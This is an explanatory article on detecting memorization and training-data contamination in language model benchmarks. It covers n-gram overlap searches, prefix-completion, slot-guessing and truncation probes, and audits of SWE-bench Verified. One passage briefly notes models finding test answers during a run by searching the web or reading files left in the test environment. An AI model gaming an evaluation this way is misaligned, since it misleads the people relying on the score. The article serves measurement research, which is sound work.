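# Detecting Memorization and Training-Data Leakage in Language Model Benchmarks

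## What contamination, memorization and score inflation mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure a language model's ability in an area such as school mathematics, programming or law. The score is usually the share of questions the model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and other people use them to choose between models. These people mostly want to know how a model will do on questions outside the benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a benchmark score as supporting an inference about a capability. For example, a model that solves 90 percent of a few hundred arithmetic problems should solve about the same share of a few hundred new ones.

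Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, word for word or reworded, in a model's training data. It can happen because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text and most benchmarks are public. Contamination makes a benchmark score a less reliable measure of the model's ability.

A school mathematics benchmark might include this question: "A ferry carries 36 cars on its first trip and a third as many on its second trip. How many cars does it carry in all?" The second trip takes 12 cars, so the answer is 48. A model that outputs 48 may have done the arithmetic, or it may have memorized the question and its answer. The output is the same in both cases, so the answer alone is not enough to tell them apart. Some detection methods search the training data for the question or check how readily the model produces its exact wording. Others alter the question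 and check whether the model still gets it right.

### How test questions reach the training data

The most obvious way for test data to enter training data is through a web crawl, in which a program downloads billions of pages. Researchers post test sets online, and other people copy them into tutorials and forum answers. Magar and Schwartz (2022) report in *Data Contamination* that OpenAI flagged over 90 percent of its own test datasets for GPT-3, its large 2020 model, as contaminated.

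Code repositories bring in copies too, but they can also contain functions that match benchmark items by coincidence. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the publicly released training data of Olmo 3 for texts equivalent to benchmark items. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained an ordinary documented function that does this. Its author may never have heard of MBPP, since programmers often need to flatten lists.

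Developers also use language models to write training text, often by rewording existing documents many times. If those documents include a test question, this produces many versions of it, which may share few words with the original. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training sets to contain more of these rewordings than Olmo's does.

Test questions can also enter the data used for post-training, which follows the main text-prediction stage and trains the model on supervised examples or by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good answers). Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3. The Olmo team, which reports results on ZebraLogic, had filtered its data for test questions but missed these. It has since corrected the error.

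Outsiders could find that mistake only because the data was open, which is unusual. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined 30 models and found public information on the overlap between training and test data for 9. The developers had released the training data for 4 of these and published their own overlap statistics for the other 5. There is little sign that disclosure has improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on disclosure, offered 34 points for information about the inputs to a model, such as training data and computing power. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of these points, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic earned at most 3 each. European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers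 are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026, some months before the European Commission gained the power to enforce the requirement. Even a full summary would not let anyone check whether the training data contained a particular test question, such as the ferry question.

### Four claims that people run together

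Someone who says that a model "has seen the test" may mean any of four things:

1. Exposure: the model's training included the item.
2. Memorization: the model stores information about that specific item, which shows in an unusually high probability of producing it.
3. Use: the model draws on the stored information when it answers the question.
4. Score inflation: exposure adds something to the benchmark score that does not carry over to fresh questions of the same kind.

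Experiments with planted questions show that each of these four stages can occur without the next, so proof of exposure does not establish the other three.

A model trained on benchmark questions may not remember them when training ends. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same text, but added randomly chosen insertions, including benchmark questions, for one model in each pair. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, got a similar result with questions repeated 144 times. The effect of the repeated questions vanished after a small model continued training on enough other text, more than five times the amount that a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of its size.

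A model also doesn't have to use what it has memorized. Magar and Schwartz mixed 100 labelled copies of a sentiment dataset into Wikipedia text and trained BERT, an early language model that is tiny by present standards, on the mixture. When asked to fill in a hidden label, the model did about 15 percentage points better on examples from the mixture than on examples it had not seen, so it had memorized something. They then trained it on the sentiment task in the usual way and tested it again, and its advantage on the familiar examples was below one point. BERT differs a good deal from current models, so these effect sizes should not be assumed to hold for them, but the experiment establishes that a model can memorize examples and still gain little from them on the task.

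A model can use a memorized answer without inflating its score. If it can divide 36 by 3 but still recalls the final answer, 48, from memory, it would have earned the point anyway. Memorization can also lower a score. Wei and colleagues planted items from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank and two candidate words, and later tested near-copies in which a small change alters the right answer. Accuracy was worse on these than on items the model had never seen. When they planted items as multiple-choice questions and asked them as fill-in-the-blank questions, accuracy fell further as the number of planted copies rose. The remembered text most likely interfered with the answer.

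In other cases, all four claims are true together. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), for example, planted benchmark questions in the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy rose by about one point on questions repeated 4 times and by 19 points on questions repeated 144 times.

Inferring contamination from memorization is no safer. In another part of the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the model on sequences that had never appeared verbatim in its training data, and it completed 74.4 percent of them word for word. A perfect completion is therefore weaker evidence of verbatim exposure than it seems.

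Some researchers would rather drop the first claim and keep the last. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define contamination as inflated performance that does not generalize, whatever produced it. They argue that internet-scale training sets almost certainly contain some test questions, so their presence alone is not very informative. They also point out that a developer can inflate a score without training on any test questions, by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark. Both points are sound, but under this definition a model that trained on the whole test and forgot it is not contaminated, while a model whose score fails to generalize for reasons unrelated to its data is. Separate terms for leaked questions and misleading scores are useful because they are different problems that require different evidence.

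### What can leak besides the question

A test can also lose its value even when none of its questions have leaked. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leakage through training by what the leaked information is about.

A leak may involve the benchmark item itself, whether copied, translated or reworded. This is contamination in the sense defined above, and keeping the questions private prevents it. A leak may also involve the source document used to write the item. For example, the questions in a clinical genomics benchmark may be private, but if they were built from published case reports that are in every large web crawl, a model can recall which gene a report named. Finally, a leak may involve a later outcome, as when a question asks the model to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease, but the training data extends past the discovery.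 Forecasting questions are especially prone to this.

The remaining case is a question that follows a familiar pattern. The ferry question could be new and still resemble thousands of exercises in which one quantity is a fraction of another, so a model would only need to put the numbers into a template it had already learned. Whether this counts as leakage is debatable, because good pupils also learn common patterns. Angulo and colleagues set no general threshold. They say the answer depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, and they ask anyone who reports a score to fix a set of altered questions in advance and publish the difference in scores.

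The scheme is useful in practice because it shows how little a private test set guarantees, since keeping a test private prevents only leakage through the test items themselves. It is less clear how well other people can apply the scheme. Two outside coders used categories built on it to judge what 29 published evaluation documents disclosed, and their chance-corrected agreement on single categories ranged from 0 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was low partly because the documents contained almost nothing on leakage through sources, outcomes or patterns. Angulo and colleagues separately list cases where a model finds answers during the test run, by searching the web or reading files left in the test environment, because these cases arise from the run and not from the training data.

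### Searching open data for overlap

When the training data is open, the direct way to detect contamination is to search the data for the test items. An overlap search marks a test item as contaminated if it shares a long enough n-gram with the training data. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes text. OpenAI set n at 13 for GPT-3 and looked for shared stretches of 50 characters for GPT-4.

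Both rules flag a web page that quotes the ferry question in full. If the page instead says "takes" for "carries" and "crossing" for "trip", the longest run of words it shares with the question shrinks to eight, "and a third as many on its second". Both rules then pass the page as clean, although anyone who read it would know the answer to the test question. The rules can also flag pages that don't contain a test question, because the question may quote a famous passage or open with a stock instruction that appears on many other pages. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) notes that n-gram analyses can produce many false positives for the presence of test data.

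Developers have also used overlap search to estimate how much contamination affects scores. They split a benchmark into "dirty" questions, which have a match in the training data, and "clean" ones, which do not, and compare the scores. Bordt and colleagues trace the practice from GPT-3 to Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, whose developers estimated possible gains of up to 8 points on the benchmark PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag. GPT-4's developers, by contrast, concluded that contamination had very little effect on their results. If the search misses a question that was in the training data, that question is counted as clean and may raise the clean group's score, which narrows the gap and can make contamination look harmless.

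Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much a search can miss by collecting pairs of benchmark items and equivalent training texts and running published filters over them.

| Filter | Pairs removed, CodeForces (contest programming) | Pairs removed, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

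These figures are less damning than they look. Under the paper's definition, a training text is equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes more general problems that share hardly any wording with the test, which no text filter could be expected to find. The method is still the best available for finding plain copies.

### Testing a finished model

When investigators can't examine the training data, they can use a probe, which is a test applied to a trained model to infer whether its training included an item or a benchmark. What a probe can detect depends on the investigator's access to the model. With black-box access, the investigator sees only the text the model writes. With grey-box access, the investigator also sees the probability the model gives to each token, which anyone can compute for a model with published weights.

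Weak memorization can raise the probability a model assigns to a text without changing the model's output. In Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller of their two datasets, Wikipedia passages planted 4 times had measurably higher probabilities than passages left out. A test that required the model to reproduce the text showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. A model may therefore have seen a text, and even memorized it to some extent, when a black-box probe finds nothing. For this reason, Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as a valid entry in contamination reports on closed models.

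A probe can wrongly flag a question as exposed when the model never saw it, or miss one that the model did see. Suppose an investigator tests a probe on 100 unseen questions and 100 seen ones, and it flags 5 of the unseen questions and 40 of the seen ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of unseen questions it flags, is 5 percent. Its power, the share of seen questions it flags, is 40 percent. The probability that a flagged question was actually seen also depends on how common exposure is. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions of which the model saw 20, this probe would correctly flag about 8 questions and wrongly flag about 49.

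Most probes produce a number for each item, and the investigator picks a threshold above which the number counts as evidence of exposure. A stricter threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the power. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen exposed item gets a higher number than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe with a respectable AUROC can still detect almost nothing when the false-positive rate has to be low, which is why many researchers also report power at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Bordt and Pawelczyk do so for a hidden mark they added to training text.

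Each of these figures requires matched controls, which are items known to be absent from the training data but otherwise like the items under test. If the controls are newer, shorter or easier, the probe may detect that difference and the investigator will mistake it for exposure. *Hubble* avoids this problem because the items added to the training data were chosen at random. For a commercial model, suitable controls are hard to find. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that most of the older detection methods they tested need a threshold tuned on uncontaminated samples for each model and benchmark, which in practice nobody has.

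### The ferry question under four probes

Four probes need only black-box access to the model. In prefix completion, the investigator gives the model the opening of a benchmark item and checks whether it produces the rest. In the paraphrase probe, the investigator compares the model's behaviour on the original item and on a rewording with the same answer. The perturbation probe involves changing numbers, names or conditions in the item, which usually changes the answer. The abstraction probe compares the model's results on the benchmark with its results on new questions that need the same skill but share no text or template with the benchmark.

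The table shows the expected result of each probe for two extreme models. The first has memorized the ferry question but cannot do the arithmetic, and the second can do the arithmetic but was not trained on the question. Both answer the original question correctly.

| Probe | What the model receives | Memorized, cannot solve | Can solve, never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix completion | "A ferry carries 36 cars on its first trip and" | The original ending, word for word | A plausible ending of its own, such as "28 on its second" |
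| Paraphrase | "On the way out, 36 cars board a ferry. One third of that number board for the return. What is the total?" | Often a wrong answer, because the familiar wording is gone | 48 |
| Perturbation | The original question with 45 cars in place of 36 | 48, or some other wrong number | 60 |
| Abstraction | "Readers borrowed 60 books from a village library on Monday. Tuesday's loans came to a quarter of Monday's. Find the two-day total." | No better than a model without exposure | 75 |

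Prefix completion tests whether a model has memorized an item, but not whether the memory affects its answers. The other three tests measure how well the model performs once the stored text no longer fits the question, so they give evidence about whether it uses that text and whether its score is inflated. Real models are seldom at either extreme. A model that has memorized the ferry question and can also divide by three will complete the prefix and answer all the other versions correctly, and its score on that item is no higher than it would have been without exposure.

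The paraphrase row is the least reliable. A model may have stored the question in a form that survives rewording, particularly if its training data held several versions. Dekoninck and colleagues accounted for this in their experiments by training some models on actual benchmark items and others on rewordings. They expected the first group's scores to drop on both reworded and new questions, and the second group's to drop only on new ones.

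A single wrong answer is weak evidence in any of these rows, because capable models sometimes get easy arithmetic wrong. Investigators therefore run a probe on hundreds of items and compare average scores. A lower average on the new questions may only mean that they are harder than the old ones. To account for this, Dekoninck and colleagues give both sets to a group of reference models and check whether the suspect model's score drops more than theirs.

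## Prefix completion: asking the model to finish the question

Prefix completion is the most direct of the four black-box probes. The inference behind it runs as follows:

1. The rest of the item is too specific to guess from the opening.
2. The model produces it anyway.
3. So the model's training data contained the item.

The test depends mostly on inferring memorization from an exact completion, and that inference is safer for some items than for others. After "A ferry carries 36 cars on its first trip and", few people would write "a third as many on its second trip" by chance. If the prompt continues to "How many cars does it", most people would write "carry in all?" or something close. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model perfectly completed many sequences it had not seen, so an exact completion does not by itself prove memorization.

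The third step also needs care, because a model that trained on a news article can finish a benchmark item that quotes the article, even if it never trained on the benchmark.

### Naming the dataset in the prompt

The first people to try this on ChatGPT simply asked it to print the opening items of a dataset. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, repeated the request with GPT-4 on 14 dataset splits (a split is the training, validation or test part of a dataset). Every time they got details such as the data format and no actual items, probably because of filters against reproducing copyrighted text. They proposed this procedure instead:

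1. Draw ten random items from one split.
2. Cut each item at a random point. If the item is a pair of sentences, keep the first sentence and the label.
3. Ask the model to finish the item, using a "guided" prompt that names the dataset and the split and asks for the exact wording.
4. Ask again with a "general" prompt that leaves out both names.
5. Compare the completions with the true text.

One example comes from WNLI, a dataset about what pronouns refer to. A dog chases a cat up a tree, and the text ends "It waited at the top." When given the guided prompt, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which exactly matches the dataset's second sentence. When given the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence of its own about the cat and the dog.

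Golchin and Surdeanu tried two rules for judging a whole split from ten items. The first flags the split if guided completions overlap with the true text significantly more than general ones do. They measured overlap with BLEURT, a trained model that rates similarity of meaning, and with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The second rule flags the split if at least one of the ten completions is an exact match or at least two are near-exact, as judged by GPT-4.

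ROUGE-L can give a guess a high score. Suppose a model finishes the ferry question with "28 on its second trip. How many cars does it carry altogether?" The quantity is wrong, and the model has plainly not recalled the item. But 10 of the completion's 12 words appear in the same order in the 16-word true ending, so the score is 2 × 10 / (12 + 16), or 0.71 out of 1. Exact match scores the same completion 0.

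This is presumably part of why the overlap rule gave uneven results. The rule, scored by ROUGE-L, agreed with two human experts on 13 of 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 7 of 14 for GPT-3.5, which is chance level. The GPT-4 judge agreed with them on 14 of 14 splits for GPT-4 and 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5, which the paper reports as 92 to 100 percent accuracy. The method indicated that GPT-4 had memorized items from the test or validation splits of AG News, WNLI and XSum, three standard language datasets at the time.

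The accuracy figures need heavy discounting. The experts did not know what was in OpenAI's training data. They read the same kind of completions that GPT-4 judged and applied the same rule of one exact or two near-exact matches, so "accuracy" here means that GPT-4 and the experts agreed on what counts as a match. For GPT-3.5, the experts flagged one split and the judge flagged none, so it scored 13 out of 14, the same as a judge that always answered "clean".

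Golchin and Surdeanu checked the probe on two models known to have trained on benchmark data. For the first check, they trained GPT-3.5 further on training items from three datasets, and the probe then found at least one exact match in each. For an item about Jupiter's moons, the original model had written a long paraphrase, while the retrained model wrote the dataset's exact ending, "Jupiter has twelve moons." However, the retraining text gave the dataset's title and split next to each item, as the guided prompt does, and copies on the web often lack both. The second check, on GPT-4, was closer to real conditions. OpenAI had disclosed that it trained GPT-4 on part of the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the probe found near-exact copies of items from that split.

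Naming the dataset in the guided prompt can improve a completion even without contamination, because the name also conveys the dataset's format. WNLI items, for example, typically repeat the last clause with the pronoun replaced by a noun, so a model that had only read a description of WNLI could turn "It waited at the top" into "The cat waited at the top" without having seen that item. This weakens the paper's argument that, because the prompts differ only in the dataset and split names, only contamination can explain a better guided completion.

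Ten items is also a small sample. If a model can recite 5 percent of a split, ten random items have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one that it can recite. If an unexposed model can guess 2 percent of the endings exactly, the rule will wrongly flag about 18 percent of clean splits.

### Hiding a wrong answer option

A knowledgeable model can infer the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but the wrong answers are much harder to work out because the question writer could have chosen any of a great many. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) based a probe on this, called Testset Slot Guessing or TS-Guessing, in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. The investigator shows the model the question, the correct option and all but one of the wrong options, and asks it to supply the missing one.

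Before asking models to fill in a missing answer option, Deng and colleagues removed questions with yes/no or true/false options, questions with mathematical symbols, and questions where any two options had a ROUGE-L score above 0.65, since a model could construct a missing option from a similar one. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects, ChatGPT reproduced the missing option exactly 52 percent of the time and GPT-4 57 percent. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the rates were 12 percent for ChatGPT and 10 percent for GPT-4. Neither model exceeded 2 percent on the commonsense benchmarks PIQA and HellaSwag.

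A rate above half on MMLU is hard to attribute to luck, but benchmarks differ in how guessable their options are, and one of the paper's own successes involves an option that is easy to guess. The question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China, and the hidden option was "Drug traffickers". The three wrong options must all be nonstate actors that do threaten the United States, and most people would list drug traffickers among them. The filters remove options that resemble each other, but not options that the question makes obvious.

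A second version of the probe hides a key word in the question, as in "Where did ___ cookies originate?" (the word is "fortune"). On TruthfulQA, Claude-instant-1 guessed 22 percent of these words correctly, and 42 percent when the prompt included the web address that the dataset lists as the question's source. The address may have helped the model recall a memorized question, but it may just as well have hinted at the missing word, because web addresses often contain the name of their subject.

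Deng and colleagues checked the probe by training ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, and its rate rose to nearly 100 percent, so the probe does detect heavy, recent exposure. Low scores are less reliable, because most of the other open models they tried gave the correct answer to the question whatever the instructions said. A model that does this will score near zero however much of the test it has memorized.

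Researchers still use this method. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied it to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed far fewer hidden options on newly generated questions in machine learning and finance than on existing benchmarks in those fields. This is consistent with contamination of the older benchmarks, provided that the new wrong options are about as easy to guess as the old ones. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used the probe in a riskier way, as one of three screens for choosing pairs of models and benchmarks to treat as uncontaminated. The other two screens were based on token probabilities. A low guessing rate supports treating a pair as uncontaminated only if the probe would have detected exposure, and it would not detect exposure in models that ignore the instruction.

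### Cutting problems at 40, 60 and 80 percent

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, returned to plain truncation, with no dataset names or hidden options. They gave the model the first 40, 60 or 80 percent of each mathematics problem and let it continue. They ran the models without chat formatting and always took the most probable next token. They scored the continuation by exact match with the rest of the problem, by ROUGE-L, and by whether it went on to give the correct final answer.

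One example comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B continued with the original wording, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and then solved the problem correctly, getting 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, produced a different question, about divisors, and answered that one.

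The table gives exact-match rates for Llama3.1-8B and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematical version of the Qwen model.

| Benchmark | Model | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
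| | Llama3.1-8B | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year across two papers. The 2025 round took place after both models were released, so neither can have trained on it. Given the first 80 percent of each problem, Qwen still completed 5 of the 30 word for word, and Llama completed 3. These must have been guesses, since AIME problems often end with a stock request to find m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms, and anyone familiar with the competition could write that ending. Thirty problems are too few to measure the rate precisely, but it is well above zero. Llama's 17.8 percent on MATH-500 in the same column is therefore poor evidence of exposure, as is any single completion from an 80 percent prefix.

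The shorter prefixes are much more informative. Qwen completed 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from a 60 percent prefix, whereas neither model completed any problem from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench at 60 or 40 percent. Qwen's strength in mathematics can't explain that, because it would help on the newer problems too. Qwen doesn't recite every old benchmark, either. It completed only 0.4 percent of problems from MinervaMath, which dates from 2022, from the same prefix length. Differences in wording between benchmarks could account for some of the gap between MATH-500 and the newer problems, so matched controls would be better than problems that are only newer, but the gap is large enough to allow for some error of this kind.

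ROUGE-L separates the cases less well than exact match does. Given the first 60 percent of each LiveMathBench problem, both models scored about 32 out of 100 without producing a single exact match. Mathematical prose has enough stock phrasing that any competent continuation shares about a third of its words, in order, with the original. Qwen's score of 78 on MATH-500 is far above that baseline, but Llama's 41 is not.

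The third measure, answer accuracy, is the one that bears on benchmark scores. Given 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer 53.6 percent of the time, against 72.2 percent with the complete problems. Wu and colleagues contrast this with 2.4 percent for Llama3.1-8B. That comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6 percent of the complete problems in the same setting. The post-trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6 percent of the complete problems and 15 percent of the truncated ones. Either some truncated problems can be answered by luck or Llama has had some exposure too, but Qwen's rate on them is still more than three times as high.

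On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 4 of the 30 problems when it saw them in full and 4 when it saw only the first 40 percent of each. If those were the same four problems, the remaining text did not help. The model could also recite the last fifth of 17 of the problems, so it had evidently memorized many questions without being able to give their answers. An audit that reports only completions therefore doesn't measure how much a score is inflated.

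### What this did to the random-reward experiments

The Qwen result mattered beyond contamination research because it bore on a puzzle in reinforcement learning. In a common method of training models on mathematics, the model writes several answers to a problem, receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Earlier in 2025, Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. One interpretation was that the training mainly draws out reasoning habits a model already has, so the quality of the reward hardly matters.

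Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, and so did rewards for matching a popular wrong answer, but neither gave Llama3.1-8B-Instruct a lasting gain. Much of Qwen's improvement came from format. The untrained model scored 50.6 percent with the official chat formatting and 72.2 percent without it, and training under random rewards largely brought it back to a level it could already reach.

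They attribute the rest to memorized answers and propose a mechanism by which random rewards could bring these out. The training algorithm, GRPO, limits how strongly one round of updates can change a token's probability. In their example, the new probability should stay between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. Without this limit, random rewards would average out, because they push a token's probability up about as often as down. With the limit, once a probability has risen past the upper bound, the algorithm ignores further upward pushes but lets downward ones through. Below the lower bound, it ignores downward pushes and lets upward ones through.

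For a token with a probability of 0.5, the bounds are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two corrections roughly balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper bound would be 1.02. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, only the upward correction can apply, and the token tends to become more probable regardless of the reward. Random rewards therefore reinforce tokens that already have high probabilities, which on MATH-500 consistently include the numbers in Qwen's answers. On RandomCalculation, a set of freshly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen's probabilities were more spread out, and only correct rewards produced steady gains.

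The mechanism works for any high-confidence token, though, and a model can be confident because it can solve the problem. Long arithmetic expressions are also a different kind of task from competition problems, so the comparison can't fully separate memory from ability. The completion results do establish the narrower point that a higher MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5 may reflect better retrieval of stored answers. A training method that has only raised Qwen's score on that benchmark has not been shown to improve reasoning, so Wu and colleagues recommend testing on uncontaminated problems and on more than one family of models.

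### Recovering code fixes

Programming benchmarks suit prefix completion because source code is full of arbitrary choices that are hard to guess. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code as it stood at the time. It has to write a patch, a set of code changes, that passes hidden tests. The project's own fix, known as the gold patch, is public.

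OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit in which one model interrogated others:

1. GPT-5 received a task's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. It questioned a target model for up to 15 turns and changed its approach according to the replies. It could also write the first words of the target's answer.
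3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the target had produced, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much itself.
5. Staff reviewed by hand the strong examples that OpenAI published.

The three models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each reproduced a gold patch or exact details of a task description for at least some tasks.

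The example from Gemini is the most convincing. The prompt asked for the text and patch of a task but gave only its ID. The task came from Django, a framework for building websites. The bug was that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, because the pattern it used to check them ended in `$`, which also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places. Gemini described the bug and produced both changed lines, with the right file and line positions. Any good programmer could write this patch from the bug report, but the prompt did not include the report.

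The published example from GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence of memorization. The prompt quoted part of the issue, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`, so checking for a missing username is the obvious fix. The only surprising part of the model's patch is that it also checks for a missing password, as the gold patch does.

None of this proves that the models trained on SWE-bench itself. Each task ID includes the number of the original change on GitHub, so a model could have learned there which patch goes with which number. The distinction hardly matters when interpreting a score, because the solution was in the training data either way.

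OpenAI's audit does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, or how often the same 15-turn interrogation would extract "strong" evidence about a task the model had never seen. The second rate matters because the prober has the answer, adapts its questions and gets many attempts. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. The same pipeline found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This suggests that the procedure does not produce recitations by itself.

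OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, for instance because the tests require details missing from the instructions. These design faults are unrelated to leaked data, but they show that a benchmark can look fairly clean under this probe and still be a poor measure.

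In a follow-up, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each task description to the model piece by piece, from general to specific, and look for correct details in its answers that the prompt had not yet given. Every model tested showed some evidence of leakage on more than 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18 percent. The lower figure is the better guide to memorization of solutions, because the higher one also counts tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which anyone who knows the project well could do.

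### Naming the file to edit

To test what models knew about a project, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the project's name and the text of an issue, without access to the code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch.

| Source of the issues | Accuracy across models |
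|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | at most 53% |

Some issues name the file, so Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis without issues that contained file paths or import statements, and the ordering stayed the same.

Much of the 76 percent is probably ordinary familiarity with the projects. If an issue says that Django's username validator accepts line breaks, someone who knows Django will look in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. For many of these tasks, then, the first step of the inference fails, because the answer is not too specific to guess. The most useful comparison is with newer issues from the same projects, because it holds knowledge of the project roughly constant. On those issues, the top and bottom of the range are 8 to 10 points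 lower. This drop is the part that memorization of particular tasks might explain, although the newer issues could also be harder or concern files that have since moved. The drop is larger on outside projects, which include PyTorch and pandas, but it also reflects differences in how those projects organize their files.

Liang and colleagues also deleted from a file the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the models to rewrite them. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the output also occurred in the true code. The highest share was 34.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. On newer issues from the same projects it was 18.2 percent, about the same as on outside code. Because the higher overlap disappears on newer issues, this result is clearer evidence than file naming that the models memorized the benchmark's solutions.

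Their third test is prefix completion proper, in which the model sees the lines of code before an edit and continues from there. The share of tasks in which the model reproduced at least one edited passage exactly ranged from 11.7 percent for o3-mini to 31.6 percent for Claude 4 Opus. But many bug fixes change only a line or two, and a stronger model will guess more short lines correctly. Without a rate for code the models had never seen, it is hard to know how much of the 31.6 percent comes from memorization.

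### When the model does not complete the item

A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The model may not have memorized the item, or it may have memorized it too weakly for the text to appear in its output, as with the least-repeated passages in *Hubble*.

Post-training can also suppress recitation. Wu and colleagues ran their truncation test on two versions of Qwen3-14B, giving each the first 60 percent of every MATH-500 problem. The base version, which had not been through post-training, reproduced the rest exactly 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent for the post-trained version. The post-trained version almost certainly had the same exposure to the problems through the base version, but post-training teaches a model to respond to text, and continuing a fragment word for word is seldom a useful response. Answer accuracy fell less steeply, from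 49.6 to 24.8 percent. An auditor who had only the post-trained model's exact-match score would have found much weaker evidence of contamination in the same training data.

The prompt's format also affects the result. When Wu and colleagues put the truncated problems in the official chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer accuracy fell from 53.6 to 20.2 percent. Users of commercial chat models usually cannot remove the chat format. Where the provider allows it, they can push the model back towards continuing a text by writing the start of its reply, as GPT-5 did in the SWE-bench audit with phrases such as "Let me be precise about the wording".

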